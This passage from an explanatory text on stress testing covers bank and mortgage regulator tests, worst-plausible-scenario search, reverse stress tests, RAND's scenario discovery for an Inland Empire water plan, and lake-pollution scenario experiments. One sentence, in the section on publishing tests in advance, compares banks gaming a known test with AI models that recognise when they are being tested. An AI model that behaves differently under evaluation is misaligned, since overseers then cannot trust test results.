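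An earlier alarm would also have had drawbacks. To meet a sudden demand for capital in late 2006, the companies would have had to sell a lot of stock, charge higher fees or buy fewer mortgages. Frame and colleagues warn that this would have made mortgages harder to get and might have made the financial crisis worse. A test that included future purchases could have raised the capital requirement more gradually.

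### Silicon Valley Bank

OFHEO had at least tested interest rates in both directions. In 2022, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which tests large American banks, used a severe scenario in which government bond rates fell and stayed very low. The Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the Fed models its severe scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, in which inflation and interest rates usually fell.

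Rates rose instead, which lowers the value of existing bonds. Silicon Valley Bank, with more than $200 billion in assets, lost money on its bonds and failed in March 2023. But the scenario wasn't the reason regulators missed the problem, because the bank had never taken the test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023), the bank had only recently entered a size class that the Fed tested every other year.

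A scenario with rising rates might not have been enough either. The bank had chosen an option that kept unrealised losses on some of its bonds out of its official capital. The direct cause of its failure was a sudden withdrawal of deposits, and a capital test does not measure whether a bank has enough cash to survive one.

### Searching for the worst plausible future

Regulators could instead limit how implausible a future may be and let an algorithm find the most damaging one within that limit. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes this because people who pick scenarios by hand may overlook ones that are plausible and harmful. Some of the scenarios they do pick are so far-fetched that managers don't know whether to act on them.

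Their measure of implausibility is the Mahalanobis distance. If $r$ is the list of factor values in a future, $\mu$ the list of their averages, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together, the distance is

$$d(r) = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\mu)}.$$

With a single factor, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also depends on whether the factors are moving together in their usual way. Suppose two factors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. A future in which both rise by 1 has a distance of 1.05. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the distance is 3.16.

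A simpler case shows how the search works. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent factors, each with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a portfolio lose $3x + 4y$. The distance is then $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, so the futures within distance 2 fill a disc. A tester who is mainly worried about $x$ might pick the point (2, 0), where the loss is 6. The largest loss in the disc lies in the direction of (3, 4):

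$$(x, y) = 2 \cdot \frac{(3,4)}{5} = (1.2,\ 1.6), \qquad 3(1.2) + 4(1.6) = 10.$$

Both points are equally plausible by this measure, but the hand-picked one shows only 60% of the possible loss.

Earlier researchers had searched for the worst loss in a region that contained a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. Breuer and colleagues object that the result then depends on how many factors the model includes, even if some are irrelevant. If two managers held the same bonds, but one described interest rates with 150 factors and the other with 310, the second would find a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. In the two-factor example, the 95% disc has a radius of 2.45 and a worst loss of 12.2. Adding eight factors that have no effect on the portfolio would raise the radius to 4.28 and the worst loss to 21.4. If the radius were fixed instead, adding those factors would not change the worst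 loss.

### Loans in Swiss francs

Breuer and colleagues tried their method on a simulated portfolio of 100 loans, worth a million euros in total. In one version the customers had borrowed in euros, and in the other they had borrowed in Swiss francs but earned euros. The hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in GDP, with every other factor set to its expected value given that fall. Breuer and colleagues show that this is the most plausible way to fill in the rest of a scenario. The scenario lay at distance 5.42, and they searched for the worst future at the same distance. The table gives the expected profit in euros.

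| Loans | Average future | GDP falls 3% | Worst future at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, weaker borrowers | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Francs, stronger borrowers | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euros, stronger borrowers | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The recession was a reasonable guess for the euro loans but nearly useless for the franc loans. It reduced the expected profit on franc loans to weaker borrowers by 51 euros, while the worst future reduced it by about 114,000 euros. The loss in that future exceeded the 80,000 euros of capital that the rules required for the portfolio. The danger was a rise in the franc, which made the debts larger in euros and caused more customers to default.

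Small and large changes in the exchange rate had opposite effects on weaker borrowers' franc loans. Within distance 2, the worst future for these loans had a weaker franc, because the bank's interest margin was paid in francs and was then worth less in euros. Within distance 4, it had a much stronger franc. A tester who tried only small changes would have concluded that the bank should worry about a falling franc.

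The search also found losses that occur only when factors combine. For euro loans to weaker borrowers, in the worst scenario within distance 6, the fall in GDP alone accounted for 62% of the loss and the rise in interest rates alone for about 10%. The remaining 28% appeared only when both happened together, so testing one factor at a time would have missed it.

### Starting from the failure

In reverse stress testing, the tester first decides what counts as failure and then looks for the most plausible future that causes it. In the two-factor example, the largest loss within distance $d$ is $5d$. If a loss of 8 would ruin the company, the nearest ruinous future is the point (0.96, 1.28), at distance $8/5 = 1.6$. If the factors follow a normal distribution, the chance of losing 8 or more is 5.5%. Aircraft engineers have extended this kind of search to sequences of events.

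The company can also use the distance to failure to compare plans. Suppose it can buy insurance that costs 1 in every future and changes its loss to $1 + 3x + y$. The shortest distance at which it could lose 8 then rises from 1.6 to 2.21, and the probability of such a loss falls to 1.3%. The company can weigh that improvement against the certain cost of the insurance.

Comparing the two plans only in the uninsured plan's worst future would exaggerate the benefit of insurance. In that future, (1.2, 1.6), the company loses 10 without insurance and 6.2 with it, a difference of 3.8. But among futures at distance 2, the insured plan does worst near (1.90, 0.63), where it loses 7.3 and the uninsured plan loses 8.2, a difference of about 0.9. A fair comparison of the branches would search for each plan's worst future separately, then test both plans in both futures.

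The European Central Bank used reverse testing in its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk. It asked each of the 110 banks it supervises directly to describe geopolitical events that would cut its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. This gives supervisors many futures, each suited to one bank, instead of a single recession for all of them. But the banks are harder to compare because each describes a different future. Their staff also have to think of the events themselves, and they face the same difficulties as Shell's planners.

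### Plausibility comes from past data

Breuer and colleagues write that a systematic search ensures that testers miss no harmful but plausible future. This holds only for futures that the model can express and that seem plausible given past data, and history can be a poor guide to what the model should include and what is plausible.

The paper's example shows the problem. Under a normal distribution, GDP would fall by 5.42 standard deviations about once in 30 million years. In 2009, the year the paper came out, the euro area's economy shrank by more than 4%. For the franc loans, the worst future within distance 6 was a fall in the euro to 1.19 francs, and in August 2011 the euro fell close to one franc. The search found the right danger for those loans, but the estimated odds were far too low.

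The two-factor example shows how much such an error can matter. Suppose the data on $y$ come from calm years and its true standard deviation is 2, not 1. The worst loss within distance 2 is then 17.1 instead of 10. A loss of 8 becomes possible at distance 0.94, and its probability is about 17% instead of 5.5%. The tester would not see this, because the search would still return (1.2, 1.6) and a loss of 10.

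Errors in the correlations can be just as bad. If the correlation between $x$ and $y$ in past data is −0.8, large rises in both look very implausible, and the worst loss within distance 2 drops to 4.8. If the factors then rise together in the next crisis, the company will have prepared for less than half the loss it would have expected if it had treated them as independent. Testers can guard against this by repeating the search with several estimates of the correlation, including one based only on the worst years.

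The method would probably have helped with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in one respect, because a search that treated each quarter's house prices as a separate factor would have had no reason to start with ten quarters of rising prices. But national price data from before 2006 would have made an 18% fall look very unlikely, much as it did to OFHEO and the rating agencies. And if the search had used OFHEO's default model, it would have identified the worst future using a model that predicted at most a quarter of the actual defaults.

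### Publishing the test in advance

A regulator also has to decide how much to tell the companies before it tests them. The 1992 law required OFHEO to describe its test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and its acting director told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box".

Frame and colleagues think this was harmful. Any important change to the model had to go through a public rule-making process, so OFHEO had less reason to keep improving it. The test became a "compliance exercise", and the companies had less incentive to invest in their own risk management and more room to take risks the model captured poorly.

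The case is suggestive, but we can't isolate the effect of publication from it. OFHEO depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Investors also believed that the government would rescue the companies, which weakened their incentives whether or not the test was public. Frame and colleagues don't show that the companies chose particular loans to exploit the model. Publication did not keep the test current either, since OFHEO never updated the model in the seven years that outsiders could read all of it.

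The Fed has moved towards more openness. On 30 September 2026 it voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) says the comments on models will cover important changes. Averaging starts in 2028. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two sets of market shocks each year, and the set that causes the larger loss will count.

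The rules followed a 2024 lawsuit in which, according to Hintze (2026), the plaintiffs complained that the Fed's opaque models made the results volatile. In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve Board argued that banks could plan better if they knew how much capital each line of business would require, and that this could help them lend more. Public comment may also reveal errors. For example, an outside economist with good loan data might have told OFHEO that its default model was out of date.

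The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements. Averaging alone would do that if each year's result were independent of the last. But averaging also means that only half of a sudden decline in a bank's position shows up in the first year, a delay that could matter in a repeat of 2007.

Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the rules, warned that they would weaken the test and leave banks less resilient. One reason to worry is that banks may prepare for the test instead of a crisis. Suppose a regulator announces that it will test the bank that loses $3x + 4y$ at the point (2, 0). The bank can swap investments until it loses $x + 6y$. Its loss in the test falls from 6 to 2, but its worst loss within distance 2 rises from 10 to 12.2. AI models that can recognise a test raise a similar concern.

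Early results under the more open process are inconclusive. The Federal Reserve Board put its 2026 scenarios out for comment in October 2025 and, according to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, then changed the severe scenario in response to comments and newer data. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since a reform in 2020, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The banks may have been stronger, or the scenario or models may have been less demanding. The Fed could find out as Frame and colleagues did, by running the same portfolios through the old and new scenarios with the old and new models.

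How far banks can adapt to a scenario depends partly on timing. If the Fed tests their portfolios as they stood before it published the scenario, banks can't rearrange them for that year's test. They can still learn from a published model which kinds of lending are riskier than it estimates, and that knowledge remains useful until the Fed changes the model.

Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements. 鲍 reports that he wants supervisors to use it flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then add scenarios without announcing them. If the test continues to set capital requirements, the Fed could search for each bank's worst plausible future. A bank could prepare for that search too, but within the model it could improve its result only by reducing its largest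 loss.

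## Finding where a plan fails: a California water plan

Searching for the worst plausible future requires a measure of plausibility, and water planners in Southern California did not have a good one in 2005. They had to plan decades ahead, but climate scientists could not tell them how much rain to expect. Robust decision making is meant for this situation because it lets analysts find what a plan's failures have in common without first deciding how likely each future is.

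*Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) describes robust decision making as running the analysis backwards. Planners start with a proposed plan, find the futures in which it misses its goals, use those futures to improve it, and then test the improved plan. Usually, planners agree on assumptions about the future first and then choose the plan that suits those assumptions best. With the backwards approach, people who disagree about the climate may still agree on a plan that works under both of their views.

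### The plan and the futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. In 2005 it got slightly more than half of its water from the Chino groundwater basin beneath it and imported a third. Its 2005 plan was to rely more on local water. According to RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), by 2025 the agency would use 75% more groundwater and reuse about 70,000 acre-feet of treated wastewater, more than six times as much as before. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The agency was confident the plan would work if the weather stayed as it had been, but had not yet looked at climate change.

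Researchers from RAND, an American research institute, examined that question in four workshops with the agency. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) covers the first three. *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire* (Knopman, Lempert and colleagues, 2008) covers the fourth, in which RAND compared the plan with alternatives.

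The researchers adapted a program called WEAP, which tracks where a region's water comes from and where it goes, and ran its simulations to 2040. Climate scientists combined projections from 21 global models. By 2030, summers in the American Southwest would be between 0.1 and 2°C warmer. Winter precipitation could be from 10% higher to 20% lower, with a decrease more likely than an increase. The scientists then generated hundreds of weather sequences for the agency's area across this range. Groves, Yates and Tebaldi (2008), in *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections for Regional Water Management*, explain that such sequences keep many statistical properties of the local weather record. This makes them realistic, but they may leave out kinds of drought that aren't in the record.

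The team varied eight factors, including the weather, how soon the agency would reach its recycling and groundwater targets, how much rain would soak down into the basin, how much water new housing would use, and how far climate change would reduce imports. They also varied the future costs of imported water and of programmes to save water.

The team scored each future by its total cost up to 2040, which combined the cost of supplying water with the cost of any shortages. They counted a future as a failure if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% above what the agency would pay if all its planning assumptions held.

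The plan did well when the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the team focused on 200 futures in which precipitation fell. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them. In one, the agency paid $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages.

The 60% is the share of tested futures in which the plan failed, not its chance of failing. The team chose the 200 futures to cover the plausible combinations rather than to match anyone's view of the odds, and included no wet ones. Someone who thought a wetter climate just as likely as a drier one, and who took the 200 as typical of the drier half, would put the chance of failure at about 30%. The count is more useful for comparing plans and finding the conditions that cause the failures.

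### Sampling the space widely

RAND finds those conditions with a method called scenario discovery. An analyst samples widely from the scenario space, runs the plan in each sampled future and records whether it passes or fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of the region that contains most of the failures.

*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts usually draw the sample by Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 200 futures, the computer divides each factor's range into 200 equal intervals and takes one value from each. It then shuffles each factor's values separately and combines them into futures. The worst tenth of every factor's range therefore appears in exactly 20 futures, whereas with ordinary random draws it might easily appear in 14 or 26.

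That guarantee applies to one factor at a time. Suppose a plan fails only when three factors are all in their worst tenth, which is a thousandth of the space. The chance that none of the 200 futures falls there is about

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

Torres Lahoz and colleagues use a simple measure of how thin a sample is. With $n$ runs and $k$ factors, it is

$$J = n^{1/k},$$

which is the number of settings per factor that the same runs would allow in a complete grid. They cite advice that $J$ should be at least 1.5 to 3. For 200 runs and eight factors it is 1.94, so the water study falls within that range, but its runs would not have filled a grid with even two settings per factor. Three settings each would have taken 6,561 runs.

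### Peeling away the passes

The most common algorithm for the last step is PRIM, the patient rule induction method, which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It searches for a box, meaning a set of upper and lower limits on some of the factors.

Suppose an analyst has tested a plan in 1,000 futures that vary in eight factors, and the plan fails in 200 of them. PRIM starts with a box that contains all the futures, so 20% of those inside it are failures. It then tests the removal of a thin slice from the top or bottom of each factor's range, so there are 16 possible slices. If each slice contains 5% of the futures in the box, the first cut removes 50.

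For a factor that has no effect on the plan, a slice will contain about 10 failures. Removing it leaves 190 failures among 950 futures, which is still 20%. But if the 50 futures with the smallest fall in rainfall contain no failures, removing them leaves 200 among 950, or 21.1%. PRIM removes whichever slice leaves the highest share of failures, then repeats. At 5% a time, going from 1,000 futures to 150 takes 37 steps.

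The method is patient because it cuts in small steps, so no single bad cut can do much damage. After peeling, PRIM tries adding slices back in case it has cut too far. The result is a one-sentence rule, such as "rainfall falls by more than 10% and imports fall by more than 15%".

The main alternative, CART, builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the whole space in two. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) write in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* that CART runs without supervision but typically makes many splits, which makes the result harder to explain.

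### Failure capture and density

Two numbers tell the analyst how good a box is:

$$\text{failure capture} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all failures}}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all futures inside the box}}.$$

Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, defines both this way, though he calls the first coverage. His third criterion, interpretability, is how easily people can understand the description. Descriptions are harder to understand when they use more boxes or when the boxes limit more factors.

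Suppose PRIM stops at a box with 150 futures, and the plan fails in 120 of them. The box holds 120 of the 200 failures, so its failure capture is 60%. Its density is 120/150, or 80%. The table compares it with a looser and a tighter box.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Failure capture | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Loose | 300 | 168 | 84% | 56% |
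| Medium | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| Tight | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

Tightening the medium box removes 70 futures. Only 26 of them are passes, so the density rises but the box loses 44 failures.

The plan also fails in 80 of the 850 futures outside the medium box, so a planner who assumed that it works everywhere outside the box would be wrong more than 9% of the time. The analyst can run PRIM again on those 850 futures to look for a second box, though adding one would make the result less simple.

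Bryant notes that no formula determines which box is best, and his software shows the user many to choose from. The choice depends on what the box is for. If the agency wants a warning of when to start building, missing a failure is probably worse than a false alarm, so the loose box is better. The tight box would be more useful for convincing a sceptical board that a particular combination is dangerous.

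More runs would not remove the trade-off, because part of it comes from the shape of the box. Let $x$ be the loss of rainfall and $y$ the loss of imports, each as a share of its worst value, and suppose the plan fails whenever $x + y > 1.4$. The plan fails in every future where both losses exceed 0.7, but a box with those limits captures only half of the failing futures. Lowering both limits to 0.6 captures 78% of the failing futures but cuts the density, the share of futures in the box that fail, to 88%. Lowering them to 0.5 captures 94% and cuts the density to 68%.

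A slanted boundary would fit this region exactly, and researchers have tried several algorithms that can draw one. Ter Horst and colleagues tested such an algorithm on artificial data with a failure region of known shape, and it did no better than PRIM and CART. They also point out that the test cases in earlier comparisons were often designed with a particular algorithm in mind, so claims that a newer method beats PRIM warrant some caution.

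### Three conditions at once

Scenario discovery showed that the water plan was likely to have high costs only when three conditions held at once. Precipitation had to fall a lot, climate change had to cut imports a lot, and the amount of water soaking into the Chino basin had to fall at least a little.

The 200 simulations were useful because they showed that low rainfall alone would probably not ruin the plan. The agency could also worry less about factors that were not in the description, such as how much water new housing used. Testing one factor at a time would have missed the combined effect of several factors, just as it would have missed part of the danger in the bank's euro loans.

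The three conditions may occur together more often than they do in the sample. Latin hypercube sampling combines the factors as if they were unrelated, but a drier climate could easily cause all three. If each had a one-in-four chance, all three would coincide one time in 64 if they were independent, and one time in four if they always occurred together. The box is the same in both cases, so someone has to judge its likelihood separately.

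One way to handle this is to ask how likely the box must be to justify changing the plan. Suppose extra measures cost $50 million and save $400 million in the box and nothing outside it. They are worth buying if the probability of the box is more than one in eight. Lempert describes a study of the Colorado River that made a similar comparison after running more than 24,000 futures. The analysts mapped which beliefs about the odds favoured each strategy, and people who disagreed could find their own position on the map.

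### Comparing nine plans

RAND then ran eight modified plans through the same 200 futures. Four added measures immediately and changed nothing afterwards. The measures included faster recycling, catching more storm water to refill the basin, and using water more efficiently. Under the other four plans, the agency would also track its reserve, which is the water it could get minus the water it needed. If the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would catch more storm water and do more to save water.

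The original plan failed in nearly 120 futures. Adding only the rule for later updates, under which further measures wait for a warning sign, reduced this to about 30, and adopting every measure early removed almost all the failures. One of the measures, a larger programme with the regional supplier for dry years, made temporary droughts less severe but did not help when precipitation fell permanently.

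This kind of rule depends on getting the signal in time. Suppose the reserve is steady at 50 units, then drops to zero and stays there. Its five-year average is 40 after one year, 30 after two and 20 after three. If the agency acts when the average falls below 25, it starts building only after three years. A simulation that lets new measures take effect immediately would make the rule look better than it is. Torres Lahoz and colleagues say that such adaptive plans may be the most attractive kind but are often infeasible to design.

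RAND reports that the agency used the results to explain the benefits of its existing plan to partner agencies and others, and to argue for the more aggressive measures. RAND does not name any project that the agency added or dropped because of the test, so the clearest effect was on how the agency justified its investments.

The agency's choice was also unusually easy because it expected many local sources to become cheaper than imported water, so acting early would save money as well as reduce the risk. The main reasons to hold back were staff time and the political effort of persuading the community. The agency would have found the same results much harder to act on if protection had cost more than it saved in normal years.

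Other agencies in the region have since used the method. The Metropolitan Water District, which sells imported water to the Inland Empire agency, began to stress-test its long-term plan this way in 2010, according to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*. If Metropolitan's plan fails, the Inland Empire agency loses imports. *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley Municipal Water* (Miro, 2022) describes a study of 1,872 futures for a neighbouring district that also looked for signposts, early signs that demand might exceed supply.

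### Choosing scenarios after the runs

Shell's planners wrote their scenarios first and then asked how the company would do in them, whereas scenario discovery derives its scenarios from the test results. Lempert argues that scenarios chosen by experts can be biased, inconsistent or unconnected to the decision. A box derived from the runs describes where this plan fails, so it is necessarily connected to the decision.

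That description applies only to the original plan, though. If RAND had compared the nine plans only in the three conditions that hurt the original, the other eight would have had an unfair advantage, like the insurance policy tested in the uninsured company's worst future. RAND avoided this by running every plan in all 200 futures. To improve the updated plan further, the agency would need a new description of the 30 or so futures in which that plan still failed.

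The order also matters because PRIM can find combinations of conditions that nobody thought to write into a scenario by hand. Planners at a workshop on the Inland Empire would certainly have discussed drought, but they might not have noticed that even a small reduction in the water reaching the basin could matter when rainfall and imports were both low.

PRIM can't identify a factor that nobody listed. Suppose a chemical gets into the Chino basin and forces the agency to close a third of its wells. A plan to use 75% more groundwater would make this worse, and so might the extra measures that put storm water into the basin. If the model has no setting for water quality, more runs will not reveal the problem. The analysts also choose the range of each factor before the runs, which can alter the results.

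The test can still help with an unlisted cause that acts through a listed factor. For example, an earthquake that broke the aqueducts would cut the agency's imports. A plan that works with low imports in a dry climate would probably work better after an earthquake too, and RAND notes that quicker local investment makes the agency less vulnerable to other disruptions. But an earthquake could stop imports overnight. If the model reduces them gradually over the years, passing the test is only weak evidence that the agency could get through the first month.

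Some experimental evidence suggests that scenarios improve decisions. Lempert cites a study by Gong and colleagues in which people managed a simulated fishery, and only 5% of the available options held up in the worst cases. Participants who saw scenarios chose robust options more often than those who saw forecasts. The study compared scenarios with forecasts, so it did not test whether scenarios found by an algorithm are better than scenarios written by experts.

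### Boxes that move

Critics often say the box depends too much on which futures were sampled. In the example with 1,000 futures, the medium box holds 150 futures and has a density of 80%. Sampling error alone gives that density a 95% range of about 74% to 86%. If the analyst had run only 200 futures, the box would hold about 30 and the range would be 66% to 94%. The true uncertainty is larger, because PRIM chose the box's limits to make the density high in these particular futures. A fairer check is to draw new futures and recalculate the density in the same box.

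Bryant's software also tests whether a result is reproducible, by checking whether PRIM keeps picking the same factors when run on different parts of the data. Another test estimates whether a limit on one factor could be due to luck. Suppose that dropping the limit on housing demand would enlarge the medium box from 150 futures to 160, with 126 failures (a density of 78.75%). A random 150 futures with that failure rate would include 120 or more failures about 40% of the time, so the limit should probably be dropped.

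The Inland Empire project itself produced a second description of where the plan was weak, combining dry weather, rain that came in bursts and slow progress with recycling. The two descriptions partly agree, since rain that falls in bursts probably leaves less water to soak into the basin. But the first includes imports and the second includes recycling, so a manager who had seen only one would have watched either the import supplier or the agency's own building programme, when both deserved attention.

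Researchers have recently tried to make the boxes more reliable by choosing the runs more carefully. Torres Lahoz and colleagues studied whether more greenery would reduce stress among people in Copenhagen. They used PRIM to find a first box, then placed new runs inside it or along its edges, where another result is most useful. To save time, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of a new run from the results of similar ones. This should help most when simulations are slow.

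Extra runs concentrated around known failures are unlikely to find a separate failure region elsewhere, so the analyst should keep some runs for the rest of the space. They also distort the counts. If an analyst adds 100 futures inside the medium box and 80 fail, the box now holds 200 of 280 failures. Its failure capture appears to rise from 60% to 71%, although the box has not changed. The analyst can correct for this by giving the added futures less weight.

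### Where to set the pass mark

The $3.75 billion limit is a judgement. A future that costs $3.74 billion passes and one that costs $3.76 billion fails, although the agency would hardly notice the difference. A different limit would change the number of failures and might change the box.

Analysts can answer this by repeating the analysis with several limits and trusting the conditions that appear every time. Ter Horst and colleagues mention two other options, setting limits on several outcomes at once or grouping the runs by how their outcomes behave. These are good answers, but they take more work, and a manager who wants one simple scenario may end up with several.

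A limit on total cost can also miss waste. The project described a wet future in which recycling went well and the agency paid for more supply than it needed. The total bill in such a future could easily stay under $3.75 billion, so the plan would count as a success. Measuring regret would reveal the waste, because a smaller plan would have cost less in the same future.

### One water model for every run

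The climate projections came from 21 models, but every run of the plan used the same water model. If that model is wrong about something important, testing the plan in more futures repeats the error, as it did with the mortgage-default model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

The price of a shortage may be an example. RAND assumed that the agency would cover shortages by buying more imported water in drought years, at about 2.5 times the current cost. But the original plan did worst when climate change had cut imports sharply. Other agencies would probably want the same water, and the agency might have to pay far more or find none for sale. The worst futures could then cost much more than the simulation showed.

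Analysts can treat a doubtful assumption as another factor. They could vary the price of a shortage from 2.5 to 10 times the current cost, or include futures in which no extra water is available. They could also run the plan through a second water model and compare the boxes. This flexibility is an advantage over a test whose model is fixed by law. But it only helps with assumptions that somebody doubts, and each added factor makes the sample sparser. Going from eight factors to ten would lower $J$ for 200 runs from 1.94 to 1.70.

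Better sampling doesn't solve this problem either. For the Copenhagen study, Torres Lahoz and colleagues used a model of stress based on people's emotional responses during an outdoor experiment in Lisbon. If people in Copenhagen respond differently to trees and crowds, the edge of a box will be in the wrong place, and extra runs near it will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Someone would have to measure responses in Copenhagen to find out.

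## Small scenario sets and the choice of plan: the lake experiments

RAND compared its nine water plans in one set of 200 futures. Another team might have drawn a different 200, or written four by hand, and the plans would have scored differently. This matters to the agency only if it would then have chosen a different plan. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) used a simple model of a polluted lake to study whether different scenarios would change the choice of plan.

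### A town and its lake

The lake problem is a hypothetical decision that Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock published in 1999 and that researchers often use to test planning methods. A town earns money from activities that release phosphorus into its lake. If the phosphorus rises above a certain level, the lake tips into a polluted state that can be irreversible. A plan sets how much the town may release in each of the next 100 years.

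Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, give the phosphorus level $X$ from one year to the next as

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + \frac{X_t^{\,q}}{1 + X_t^{\,q}} - bX_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the town's release, $\varepsilon_t$ is the natural inflow and $bX_t$ is the amount the lake loses each year. The fraction is phosphorus that returns from the sediment. It is tiny while the lake is clean and climbs steeply as the phosphorus level rises. Once the sediment returns more than the lake loses, the level keeps rising even if the town stops polluting. The model has five uncertain inputs.

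| Uncertain input | Range | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Average natural inflow | 0.01–0.05 | 0.02 |
| Spread of the natural inflow | 0.001–0.005 | 0.0017 |
| Share of phosphorus the lake loses each year ($b$) | 0.1–0.45 | 0.42 |
| Steepness of the return from the sediment ($q$) | 2–4.5 | 2 |
| Discount factor for later income ($\delta$) | 0.93–0.99 | 0.98 |

These ranges cover very different lakes. At the default settings, the lake can take in about 0.046 units of phosphorus a year without tipping. Natural inflow adds 0.02, so the town can release about 0.026. If $b$ is 0.1 instead, the limit falls to about 0.0025, which is less than the smallest average natural inflow, so the lake tips even if the town releases nothing. Income 50 years from now counts for 61% of its value when the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.99, but less than 3% when it is 0.93.

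### Trying 300 scenario sets

McPhail and colleagues used an optimisation program to produce 4,611 plans, each a different compromise between pollution and income. They then ran every plan in 18,000 futures, divided into 300 sets of 20 to 100.

There were three types of scenario set. Some clustered their futures around four points, much as climate researchers run many models on each of four emissions pathways. Others combined the best values of every input, then the next best, and so on down to the worst, which gives a line of futures from good to bad. The rest spread their futures evenly over the whole space.

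For each plan, McPhail and colleagues recorded the highest phosphorus level, the town's income, and reliability, the share of years in which the lake stays below its tipping level. They used 11 robustness measures to summarise each of these across a set of futures, including the worst case, the average, the largest regret and the share of futures with an acceptable result.

Switching from one type of set to another usually changed these scores by more than 10%. The even sets and the best-to-worst sets agreed most closely, because both contain futures at every level of performance. Clusters can skip some levels, which matters most for outcomes that change abruptly when the lake tips. Using 100 futures instead of 20 usually did little to make the types agree, so where the futures were placed mattered more than how many there were.

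McPhail and colleagues, however, describe the set's effect on the ranking of the plans as small and in many cases negligible. They conclude that a town using this model would reach similar decisions with any of the three types.

### What a rank correlation can hide

They compared rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, which checks whether two sets put each pair of plans in the same order. If there are no ties,

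$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the reliability of three invented plans, in percent, under four scenario sets.

| Plan | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 97 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Q | 92 | 80 | 72 | 93 |
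| R | 85 | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| $\tau$ with set 1 | | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Sets 3 and 4 each reverse one of the three pairs, so both have a $\tau$ of (2 − 1)/3. But P is still the most reliable plan under set 3, while Q overtakes it under set 4. With more plans, $\tau$ is even less useful for telling whether the best plan has changed. The 4,611 lake plans form more than 10 million pairs, so if the best plan fell to last place and the others kept their order, $\tau$ would still be 0.999.

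A town could also choose a different plan when the ranking stays the same. Suppose income is lowest under P and highest under R, and the town wants the most income it can get while keeping the lake safe in at least 90% of years. It would choose Q under set 1 and P under set 2, although $\tau$ is 1. McPhail and colleagues ranked the plans on one outcome at a time, so their test could not detect this. Changes of 10% or more in the scores could therefore matter a lot to a town with a fixed safety standard.

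### When rankings survive and when they flip

The structure of the lake problem probably explains much of the stability. If plan P never releases more than plan Q in any year, the lake is at least as clean under P in every future, so no choice of futures can put Q ahead on the average or worst phosphorus level. Income is even less sensitive, because in Eker and Kwakkel's version it depends only on the town's releases and the discount factor, not the other four inputs.

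The exceptions that McPhail and colleagues found came mostly from unusual measures. Three of the 11 measures describe how a plan's results are distributed rather than how good they are, and these sometimes ranked the plans quite differently from one scenario set to another. Rankings by best-case reliability were also unstable, but this is less worrying because almost every plan reaches 100% in some favourable future. Nearly all the plans therefore tie, and a drop to 99% for one plan can change the correlation a lot.

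Rankings can flip when each plan wins in different futures. Suppose plan A beats plan B by $g$ in most futures but loses by $h$ in the rest, and let $s$ be the share of the set in which it loses. A has the better average as long as

$$s < \frac{g}{g + h}.$$

If plan A wins by 1 in good futures and loses by 4 in bad ones, the ranking flips when bad futures make up more than 20% of the set. In the database example, the loss $h$ was so large that less than half a percent was enough to flip it. McPhail and colleagues warn that their results are probably specific to the lake. A tester with a different problem can check whether its leading plans win in different futures.

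### A fixed plan and an adaptive plan for Schiphol

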